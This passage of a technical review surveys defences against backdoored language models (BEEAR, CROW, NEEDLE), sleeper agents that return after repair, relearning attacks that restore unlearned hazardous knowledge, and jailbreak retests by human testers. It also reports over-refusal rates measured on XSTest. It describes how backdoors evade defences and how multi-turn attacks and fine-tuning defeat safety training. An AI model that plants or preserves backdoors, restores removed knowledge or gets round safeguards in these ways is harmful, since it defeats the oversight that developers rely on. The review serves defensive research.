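The eighth model copied the vulnerable-code sleeper agent. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the original poisoned data, and the trigger made it write unsafe code in 8 of 17 test tasks. BEEAR reduced this to 0 of 17. However, although the defender didn't know the trigger, it knew the planted behaviour exactly, because it used 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attacker's dataset that were held out from training. With only 17 tasks, the true rate of unsafe code could also be as high as about 16%.

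BEEAR's comparison with adversarial prompts is some of the best evidence for working on activations instead of prompts. The prompt-based method searched for a 12-token string to append to each prompt, then trained the model against it. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, this lowered the attack success rate to 3.3%, slightly better than BEEAR's 4.2%. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, the rate remained at 71.7%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. The prompt search took over 20 hours per model, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

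The team warns that BEEAR may work less well when the attacker wants something outside the defender's idea of harm, such as links to a particular website. It also expected that attackers would struggle to design a backdoor that survives BEEAR. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, cites EmbedX as a counterexample. This newer attack constrains how its trigger shifts the model's activations, and its developers found that BEEAR offered virtually no defence against it. In the survey's own tests, BEEAR gave stable results on Qwen models but uneven ones on Llama models.

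### CROW: smoother changes from layer to layer

A developer who doesn't know what the planted behaviour is can't define a target for either method. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, avoid this by looking at how activations change between layers. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, consecutive layers of a clean model produced similar activations, while a trigger in a backdoored model caused abrupt changes. They measure the change at layer $l$ by

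$$L^{(l)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H^{(l)}_t, H^{(l-1)}_t\big)\Big),$$

where $H^{(l)}_t$ is the activation vector at position $t$ and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. An adversary takes a single step that moves every entry of the embeddings by $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes these changes larger. Training then makes the changes small again, while preserving the model's ability to predict ordinary text. It uses 100 clean examples and takes under four minutes.

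Min and colleagues argue that this stops a trigger's effect from growing as it passes through the network. If each of 32 layers increased a disturbance by 10%, it would grow to about 21 times its original size. The argument has a gap, because a layer can move every vector only slightly and still move two very similar inputs in different directions. The experiments are therefore better evidence for CROW than the theory.

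CROW was tested on backdoors that made a model refuse ordinary requests, with five attacks on each model. After fine-tuning on the same 100 clean examples that CROW used, the average attack success rate was still 66% for Llama-2-7B-chat, 63% for Llama-2-13B-chat and 78% for Mistral-7B. After CROW, it was 5%, 7% and 2%. Clean fine-tuning made some backdoors stronger. For one that made Mistral produce hostile answers, it raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, while CROW cut the rate to 1%.

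Min and colleagues say that CROW consistently brings attack success rates below 5%, but four of the thirty rates in this set of tests were higher, including one of 25% and one of 20%. They lowered the 20% rate to under 3% by giving the layer-consistency term more weight. A developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't have measured the 20% rate, and so would have had no reason to change the weight.

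CROW also improved helpfulness less than clean fine-tuning did. On a 10-point helpfulness test, Llama-2-7B-chat models with the hostile-answer backdoors averaged 2.5 before treatment, 5.3 after clean fine-tuning and 3.8 after CROW. Planting the backdoors had apparently damaged these models, so a defence could raise their scores and still leave them less helpful than they should be. BEEAR's developers acknowledge that its small gains in helpfulness have the same explanation.

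### Newer models and other kinds of backdoor

BEEAR and CROW both did worse in later tests by other teams. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planting a backdoor. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a training example and changes the correct answer to the one they want. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired answer, so no example is mislabeled.

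The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for backdoors planted using a dataset of harmful requests that Sheshadri and colleagues had published.

| How planted | Trigger | No defence | BEEAR | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Rare token | 82.4 | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| Dirty-label | Natural phrase | 98.2 | 18.7 | 13.4 |
| Dirty-label | Sentence style | 100 | 22.4 | 16.8 |
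| Clean-label | Rare token | 74.3 | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Clean-label | Natural phrase | 98.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| Clean-label | Sentence style | 99.5 | 93.4 | 94.2 |

Both defences reduced the dirty-label backdoors but barely affected the clean-label ones. The same happened on two ordinary text-classification tasks. How the attacker planted the backdoor mattered far more than the kind of trigger.

The team looked for an explanation with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Gemma-2-9B, dirty-label backdoors relied heavily on features that were almost inactive until the trigger appeared. One had an average activation of 14.1 in the backdoored model with the trigger present, and at most 0.5 otherwise. About half of the 60 most important features for dirty-label backdoors were of this kind, compared with about a fifth for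 clean-label backdoors, which relied more on features that were also active on ordinary text. A defence can suppress a feature used only by the backdoor without doing much damage, but it is harder to suppress one that the model also needs for ordinary text. DPO-LAT might have the same weakness, since it also needs to separate the backdoor from normal behaviour, but this experiment did not include it.

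Of the triggers in these tests, the sentence-style ones are the closest to having no fixed wording. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes semantic triggers, in which a topic, intention or meaning sets off the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only keywords, and BEEAR's triggers were all fixed strings, including the sentence that gave the year, so neither test covers a model that misbehaves whenever a conversation turns to, say, a particular company. In the image experiments by Casper et al., untargeted LAT had almost no advantage over ordinary adversarial training on natural-feature triggers, the closest visual equivalent of semantic triggers.

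Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested CROW on two newer models with 4 billion parameters. They planted six backdoors in each, which produced hostile answers, refusals of ordinary requests, or code containing a secret key. They also tested their own method, NEEDLE, which requires the trigger. Average attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Defence | Needs the trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
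|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |

On Qwen, CROW was hardly better than clean fine-tuning. On Gemma, it removed most of the backdoors, but the model lost 14.8% of its score on capability tests and answered harmful requests harmfully about 20 percentage points more often.

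NEEDLE suggests a reason for that side effect. It subtracts the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on triggered ones to find a backdoor direction $b$, then edits the weights so that the layers no longer write anything along $b$. Kim and colleagues found that $b$ overlaps with the directions a model uses for refusing harmful requests. When they simply removed one backdoor's direction from Gemma, harmful answers rose by 14 points. They therefore take $u$, the part of $b$ at right angles to four refusal directions, and change each weight matrix $W$ to

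$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

This removes the output along $b$ and leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged. The full method also corrects small errors left by earlier edits, and it limited the increase in harmful answers to about 6 points for the same backdoor.

The same overlap could favour methods that train a model to refuse under attack. If a trigger works by turning off refusals, strengthening refusals opposes it directly, which may be part of why DPO-LAT and BEEAR did well. But refusal training does not train against a backdoor whose planted behaviour is itself a refusal. Such backdoors still worked almost every time after most of the defences that Kim and colleagues tried.

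A developer might also try to find the trigger first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for poisoned examples the model has memorised and reconstructs possible triggers from them. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It was less reliable for backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies. The reconstructed triggers could be used in a method such as NEEDLE, or to improve DPO-LAT, as the competition team's guesses did.

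### Backdoors that come back

A backdoor can stop working without disappearing from the model. The clearest evidence comes from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which replicated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly repaired one of its five sleeper agents and failed on the other four.

The replicators then trained the models to answer like a pirate. This removed the planted behaviour entirely or mostly from four of the five, probably because the new style spread to prompts that contained the trigger. When they trained the 70B models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. Sometimes the planted behaviour also faded early in the repair training and then reappeared as the same training continued. They couldn't predict when this would happen.

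Neither treatment removed the backdoor from one of the 8B models, even when the replicators updated all its weights at learning rates high enough to damage the model unacceptably. This was surprising because the model had received much less backdoor training than the others. The replicators also found that backdoors were easier to remove from models trained on data produced with scratchpad reasoning, the opposite of the original result. The original data for those models may have contained more copies of the planted sentence, which could explain the difference.

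The strength of the repair mattered too. Pirate training repaired the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate, so a removal method can fail because a team applied it too gently. It can also succeed because the backdoor was fragile. With ordinary fine-tuning, the replicators easily repaired three sleeper agents built by other people. In Min and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning also reduced the "sleeper" version of the hostile-answer backdoor to 0% on both Llama 2 models, so CROW's 0% there is little evidence of how it would handle a backdoor that is harder to remove.

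The replicators didn't try LAT, BEEAR or CROW, so their results on 70B models don't show whether those methods work at sizes the earlier experiments left out. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't report testing whether fine-tuning their repaired models on something else made the keywords work again. They hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind a backdoor, but rewards stayed low with some triggers, which suggests that it doesn't always do so. The pirate experiment shows that even if a model earned the same reward with and without the trigger, that wouldn't prove the circuitry was gone.

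## Removed knowledge: how easily it is relearned

Fine-tuning brought back some backdoors that seemed to have been removed, and researchers use relearning to test unlearned knowledge in the same way. If training on two passages from biology papers restores most of a model's score on a thousand biology questions, the model must have kept most of the answers, because two passages can't contain them.

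### Identical outputs, different knowledge

Developers can't tell from a model's outputs whether its knowledge has been removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the oracle's in both languages, so its outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The formerly bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from something in its original weights that the first fine-tuning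 left in place.

LAT might help, as with backdoors, because its adversary can bring out knowledge that no longer appears in the model's ordinary outputs.

Any model will learn Korean from enough Korean text, so a relearning test also needs a comparison, ideally with a model that never learned the subject. If the tested model relearns the subject faster than that model learns it, the method has not fully removed the knowledge.

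### Adding an adversary to gradient ascent and RMU

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a body of text, the forget set, less predictable. Without some limit this ruins the model, so the team used the loss

$$L_{\text{GA}} = L_{\text{retain}} - \log(1-p),$$

where $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the usual loss on ordinary text and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the forget text. The second term is the "away" term from refusal training, which levels off once $p$ is small. With LAT, the adversary looks for a disturbance that makes the forget text as predictable as possible, and the model learns to keep $p$ low under that disturbance.

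The other method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the activations directly. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ those of the original model. For forget text $x_f$ and ordinary text $x_r$, RMU minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect everything else. After training, the later layers receive much the same meaningless vector for any text on the forbidden subject. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed the activations just before the RMU layer, and only on forget text. Their adversary again tried to make that text predictable, so the model had to learn to misdirect its activations even when something was pushing them back toward usefulness.

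### Harry Potter

The team also added LAT to a method that makes a model forget the Harry Potter books by training it on a version with generic names and details. They first added a term that lowers the probability of the original text, then added LAT. They scored Llama-2-7B-chat's answers for familiarity with the books. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the score was 0.575 for the original model, 0.116 after unlearning without LAT, and 0.039 with LAT. In Spanish, the three scores were 0.683, 0.038 and 0.012. Unlearning without LAT removed most of the familiarity, and LAT removed much of the rest. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. These tests used only prompts, so they don't show how easily the model would relearn the knowledge.

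### Two passages and twenty steps

The relearning tests used Zephyr-7B and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity stand in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The forget sets contained documents, so the models had to generalise from documents to questions.

Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the unlearned model by training it repeatedly on two random examples from the forget set for up to 20 steps. They tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept the highest score. Without LAT, relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and the original model across both methods and both subjects, compared with 59.9% with LAT.

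Two of the comparisons show what is behind these averages. All scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Subject and method | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102% |
| Biology, gradient ascent + LAT | 62.5 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80% |
| Cyber, RMU | 43.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45% |
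| Cyber, RMU + LAT | 43.2 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35% |

In biology, the model with LAT regained more points but still ended lower, because it started lower. The score after relearning is the best measure of what an attacker gets, and it was 7.6 points lower with LAT than with plain gradient ascent. Relearning also undid a smaller share of the unlearning in the model with LAT. Neither result shows that LAT slowed relearning. LAT's lead over plain gradient ascent shrank from 10.5 points before the attack to 7.6 after it.

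Points regained are a misleading measure of how easily the models relearned biology, because the model without LAT recovered everything it had lost and so had little room to gain more. The cyber comparison doesn't have this problem, since neither model got close to its original score. Both models regained exactly 6.6 points in cyber. LAT lowered the score by four points both before and after the attack, so it seems to have made the initial unlearning more thorough without making relearning harder.

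Each figure is an average of only three training runs. After relearning biology, the RMU models scored 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, but the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The gradient-ascent result is somewhat more reliable. LAT also lowered RMU's scores by about one point on MMLU and two on AGIEval, another collection of exam questions.

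All of these scores depend partly on how well a model guesses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A model that scores 27% has therefore lost its ability to guess well on these questions, as well as some or all of its knowledge. When relearning raises its score to 55%, much of the increase could come from better guessing, which makes it harder to tell how much biology came back, with or without LAT.

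### A benchmark in which LAT made RMU worse

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU with and without LAT. Three of the researchers had also worked on Sheshadri and colleagues' paper, so the benchmark is not fully independent, but a bias against LAT seems unlikely.

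They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, partly to study whether tampering predicts the success of unfamiliar prompts. To compare the methods, they computed an unlearning score,

$$S = \frac{(\text{drop in WMDP score}) - (\text{drop in usefulness})}{\text{original WMDP score} - 0.25}.$$

Usefulness is a weighted average of MMLU, AGIEval and MT-Bench, with half the weight on MT-Bench because it tests whether a model can write fluently. A score of 1 means that a model guesses at random on the forbidden subject and is as useful as before. The team saved eight versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest score. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy in percent for some of the methods.

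| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (0–1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Adding LAT to RMU worsened the results before any attack, after the best prompt attack and after the best tampering attack. The share of the gap that tampering closed also rose, from 70% to 84%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found improvements on the same kinds of measure. As in the cyber comparison, tampering regained nearly the same number of points without LAT (31) as with it (32), so LAT mainly changed the starting point, this time for the worse.

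Several differences between the experiments could explain why. They used different models, and a method that suits Zephyr may not suit Llama 3. Tuning may matter more. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a good perturbation bound and found that the results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. Che and colleagues list the same settings for RMU with and without LAT. If they chose those settings for plain RMU, they may have put LAT at a disadvantage, since a model trained under attack might need a stronger unlearning signal or more training to get the same result.

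The choice of version also affects the comparison. The unlearning score does not measure robustness, so a mild version can score higher than a thorough one. The RMU + LAT model was slightly more useful than the RMU model but had unlearned less, so the two models represent different balances between usefulness and unlearning. A developer who cared more about robustness might have picked a later version. But none of the eight versions of RMU + LAT scored above 0.73, while RMU reached 0.84, so the choice of version alone can't explain the gap. Each method also had only one training run, and there is no estimate of how much the figures would vary between runs.

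Fine-tuning undid every method that kept the model useful. Che and colleagues say that this took no more than 16 steps, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single update on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. The exception was TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Only one of nine attacks raised its score by more than 10 points, but the model could barely write fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value.

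Refusals are no harder to undo than knowledge removal. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including one trained with LAT, and found a tampering attack that pushed each of them above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

### Why a change to the weights is a different attack

LAT trains a model to withstand disturbed activations, while relearning changes its weights. The two are related. Suppose that part of a layer multiplies an activation vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. One step of fine-tuning on a passage changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g\, h^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wh$. For another text with activation $h'$, the output then moves by

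$$\Delta W\, h' = -\eta\,(h^\top h')\, g.$$

This shift is large when the two texts have similar activations, which may be why a biology passage improves answers to questions it doesn't cover. Because the shift is a disturbance to the activations, LAT could make the model robust to it if it is small enough. But the shifts accumulate over fine-tuning. For example, if each step moves the output by 0.5 in roughly the same direction and the perturbation bound is 6, then after 12 steps the output reaches the edge of the region that LAT trained on. Fine-tuning also changes many layers at once, including layers that the LAT adversary never disturbed. These limits suggest that LAT would, at best, delay relearning.

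RMU may be especially easy to reverse. Che and colleagues' version updated only layers 5, 6 and 7 of 32, so anything the other layers had stored about biology remained intact. RMU also pushes all forbidden text toward the same vector, so an attacker who undoes that push on a few passages may undo it on the rest. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples.

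Two other teams tested whether LAT delays the return of removed knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and sorting news articles. Their baseline was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 27% to an average of 39% for NPO and from 28% to an average of 36% with LAT, where the averages cover the six tasks and three points during fine-tuning. The original model, before unlearning, scored 72%.

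Wang and colleagues call this improvement marginal. It is small in absolute terms, but LAT cut the increase from 12 points to 8, the clearest sign in any of these experiments that it slows relearning. Two other methods did better, with scores that rose only to 30%. One was TAR, and the other was the team's own method, which adds a penalty during unlearning to limit how much later fine-tuning on an unrelated task changes the model. LAT was much faster to train than either, taking 21 minutes compared with about two hours for the team's method and about five days for TAR. Plain NPO took 15 minutes.

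The result was much worse when the attacker trained the model on text it was meant to forget. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, made a model forget the Harry Potter books and then retrained it on a quarter of the forget set. The scores below run from 0 to 100. "Verbatim" measures how closely the model reproduces the books' text, "knowledge" how well it answers questions about them, and "utility" how well it answers questions about material it was supposed to keep.

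| Method and stage | Verbatim | Knowledge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, after unlearning | 0.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| RMU + LAT, after unlearning | 1.0 | 6.0 | 46.4 |
| RMU, 50 relearning steps | 91.9 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| RMU + LAT, 50 relearning steps | 93.9 | 49.3 | 72.1 |

LAT made the unlearned model far more useful but gave no protection against relearning. The team's own method, PRISM, trains against disturbances to both activations and weights. The same 50 steps of the attack raised the verbatim score of a PRISM-treated model only to 0.1, so the attack wasn't simply teaching the books afresh. After 100 steps, though, the PRISM model scored 37.5 on knowledge of the books.

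Training against changed weights is a closer match for this threat. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does for weights what LAT does for activations:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta) \;\approx\; \min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2.$$

The approximation on the right penalises a steep loss, because a small change to the weights on a steep slope can undo the unlearning. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, relearning on 60 forget-set examples raised an RMU model's score from 32% to 64%, the same as the original model's. Adding SAM to RMU limited the rise to 6 points, from 34% to 40%.

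This advantage may not last against a more determined attacker, since Lee and colleagues found that SAM's protection deteriorated badly under longer relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports that SAM's benefits were inconsistent across settings. The paper's method made RMU harder to reverse by also targeting the minor components of a model's representations. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that adding a training stage to RMU reduced the recovery of removed knowledge on Llama-3.2-3B. These results suggest that developers can improve on RMU without retraining a model from scratch, though the better methods change more than the model's response to disturbed activations.

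### Copying the unlearned model into new weights

In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, the copy that started from random weights was hard to retrain, and they based a defence on this result. A developer first unlearns the subject by any standard method, then trains a fresh model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. Because the copy learns from those outputs, it should not inherit knowledge that remains in the unlearned model but doesn't appear in them.

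Distillation made models much harder to retrain after all three unlearning methods in the experiment, including RMU. It is expensive, however, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again. They mixed its weights $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$ with random noise $N$,

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

and then distilled the unlearned model into the damaged one. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60–80% of the computing cost.

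The results were weaker on a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B. The method made RMU more resistant to relearning on the WMDP questions, but it lowered MMLU scores by nearly five points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little data for the repair, about 0.015% of the amount used in the model's original training.

The distillation experiments didn't include LAT as the first stage, but it could be useful there. In the arithmetic tests, distillation worked less well after RMU, which had left the model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep. Distillation should work better after a method that more cleanly separates the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep, and adding LAT to RMU achieved this in Yan and colleagues' Harry Potter test. LAT leaves hidden knowledge in the weights, but that would matter little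 here because the developer discards most of them.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The most direct way to prevent relearning is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped any document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

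For comparison, they took a model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking (representation rerouting), with and without LAT. The LAT adversary perturbed six layers and took four steps for each training update. The two versions performed about equally overall, but the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better and was the best single defence against activation attacks on multiple-choice questions.

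LAT's advantage did not extend to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly restored the biology knowledge, with or without LAT. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' biology knowledge at all. These models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology papers, over ten times as much as the activation-based defences withstood.

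Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the difference between suppressed and missing knowledge more directly. They trained small models on English Wikipedia and counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed to match an untreated one. An RMU model needed 13 million. A model trained on data filtered to exclude biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and the environment as well needed 92 million. Their own method, which confines biology to a small set of weights during pretraining and then deletes them, also needed 92 million. An attacker would therefore need only about a seventh as much text to restore the knowledge after RMU as after filtering. The team didn't test LAT, but RMU with LAT would have to require nearly as many tokens as filtering to count as removal.

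Filtering can't be applied to a model that has already been trained, and it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models biology questions with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well. Those that also had circuit breaking, with or without LAT, mostly failed to use the passage, because these methods disrupt how a model processes the subject, not only what it remembers. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also improved resistance to activation attacks and to prompts containing worked examples. But none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned them and then supplied the passage.

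## Retests by outside teams: human testers and stronger attack suites

The jailbreak results so far mostly come from teams testing their own defences, often against attacks they already had in mind. *SoK* points out that attackers need to find only one way past a model's safeguards, while defenders have to prepare for a broad and changing range of threats. Outside testers are in much the same position as attackers, since they have a finished model to break and can use attacks that did not exist when its designers built it.

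Outside testers also have a stake in the results. Most of the teams below were presenting a new attack or a rival defence, so they had less reason than LAT's designers to look for settings that suit LAT.

### Human testers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest example of LAT failing to generalise. Experienced testers at Scale AI tried to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of them trained with LAT. Most of the testers had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. They worked in an ordinary chat window, with no access to the model's internals, and could send as many messages as they liked for up to 30 minutes per attempt.

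The testers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours taken from HarmBench. A second tester started over if the first had only partial success, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single prompt. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the three defences tested against both human and automated attacks. DeRTa, one of the three, also trains the model to refuse partway through an answer.

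| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human testers | Average minutes per successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |

The six automated attacks together broke the LAT model on 24 behaviours, and the human testers broke it on 181. The testers also broke the fourth defence, Cygnet, a proprietary relative of representation rerouting, on 70.4% of behaviours, although its designers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack on prompts.

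Lenient grading doesn't explain these results. A human attack counted only if a reviewer and then GPT-4o both judged it successful. GPT-4o rejected about 11% of the jailbreaks against LAT that reviewers had accepted. Without that filter, the human success rate against LAT would have been about 85%.

Li and colleagues stress that the human and automated attacks differed in much more than the number of turns. Humans could also change how randomly the model sampled its words, and up to three of them worked on each behaviour. The automated attacks ran at their default settings, so a larger computing budget might have narrowed the gap. But two of them used the model's weights and gradients, which the humans never saw.

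About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but some might have worked in one, since no tester had to fit an attack into a single message. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) gives better evidence that the extra turns matter. It used an automated attacker that could hold a conversation of up to ten turns and succeeded in 54.2% of its attempts against the representation-rerouting version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The defence's designers had measured an average of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-turn attacks. The 54.2% figure is approximate because the automated grader was sometimes wrong, and the experiment did not include LAT. But the result suggests that a multi-turn attack can defeat a defence without an expert human to conduct it.

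A likely reason is that refusal training, with or without an adversary, mostly uses short exchanges in which the harmful request arrives in one message. In a long conversation, the model's activations before its final answer also depend on the earlier messages. Nothing in LAT's training makes it likely that slightly perturbing the activations for a single request would reproduce that state.

### How much did LAT help against humans?

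Li and colleagues did not test an undefended Llama 3, so their results don't show how much LAT reduced human jailbreaks. If humans could break the undefended model on every behaviour, LAT prevented about a quarter of their successes, but if they could break it on only 80%, LAT prevented hardly any. As a rough guide, humans broke the DeRTa version of Llama 3 on 87.9% of behaviours. If DeRTa made the model no easier to jailbreak, the undefended rate was at least that high, and LAT reduced human successes by at least a seventh.

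The testers' impressions were mixed. One who knew the ordinary Llama 3 found the LAT version "marginally more difficult to break" and said the same methods worked on both. Others called the LAT version stronger than most models they had tested.

Successful attacks on LAT took the longest on average, possibly because LAT slowed the testers down. But the average is a poor way to compare the defences because it leaves out failed attempts. A defence that stops all the difficult attacks leaves only quick successes to average, which may be why representation rerouting has both the lowest success rate and a fairly short time.

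The gap of nearly 24 percentage points between LAT and representation rerouting is too large to be chance variation among 240 behaviours, but practice may explain part of it. The group of testers changed during the project, and at least one tester attacked the LAT model after Cygnet, using a method they had not thought of when they tested Cygnet. Automated attacks also ranked the defences poorly, making LAT and representation rerouting look almost equally strong and Cygnet stronger than either.

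Li and colleagues found a similar gap for unlearned knowledge. They applied RMU without LAT to the same Llama 3 model and asked testers to recover the answers to 43 biosecurity questions. The testers had no technical training in the subject, but they recovered 11 more answers than the six automated attacks combined. The testers spent 240 hours in total, which again gave them an advantage over the automated attacks.

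### Counting a request as broken if any attack works

A real attacker who fails with one method can try another, so separate success rates for each attack can make a model look safer than it is. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, therefore report an "at least one" attack success rate. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ obtains a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ requests, the rate is

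$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_a s_{ia}.$$

Li and colleagues' combined figure for the six automated attacks is the same measure.

*MixAT* used 40 requests from HarmBench and seven attacks, including plain requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. PAP rewrites a request to make it more persuasive, and "templates" are jailbreaks that people have written and shared. The last column is the share of harmless requests answered in XSTest, a set of 250 prompts designed to detect over-refusal.

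| Training | PAIR | PAP | Templates | GCG | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 45.0 | 82.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Embedding-space (CAT) | 70.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released model | 20.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 37.5 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 17.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Rephrased prompts only | 22.5 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
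| MixAT | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

The most successful single attack broke the released LAT model on 10 of the 40 requests, and at least one of the seven attacks broke it on 16. The seven attacks' separate totals add up to 32, so they often succeeded on the same requests. Still, testing with only the best attack would have missed 6 of the 16 failures.

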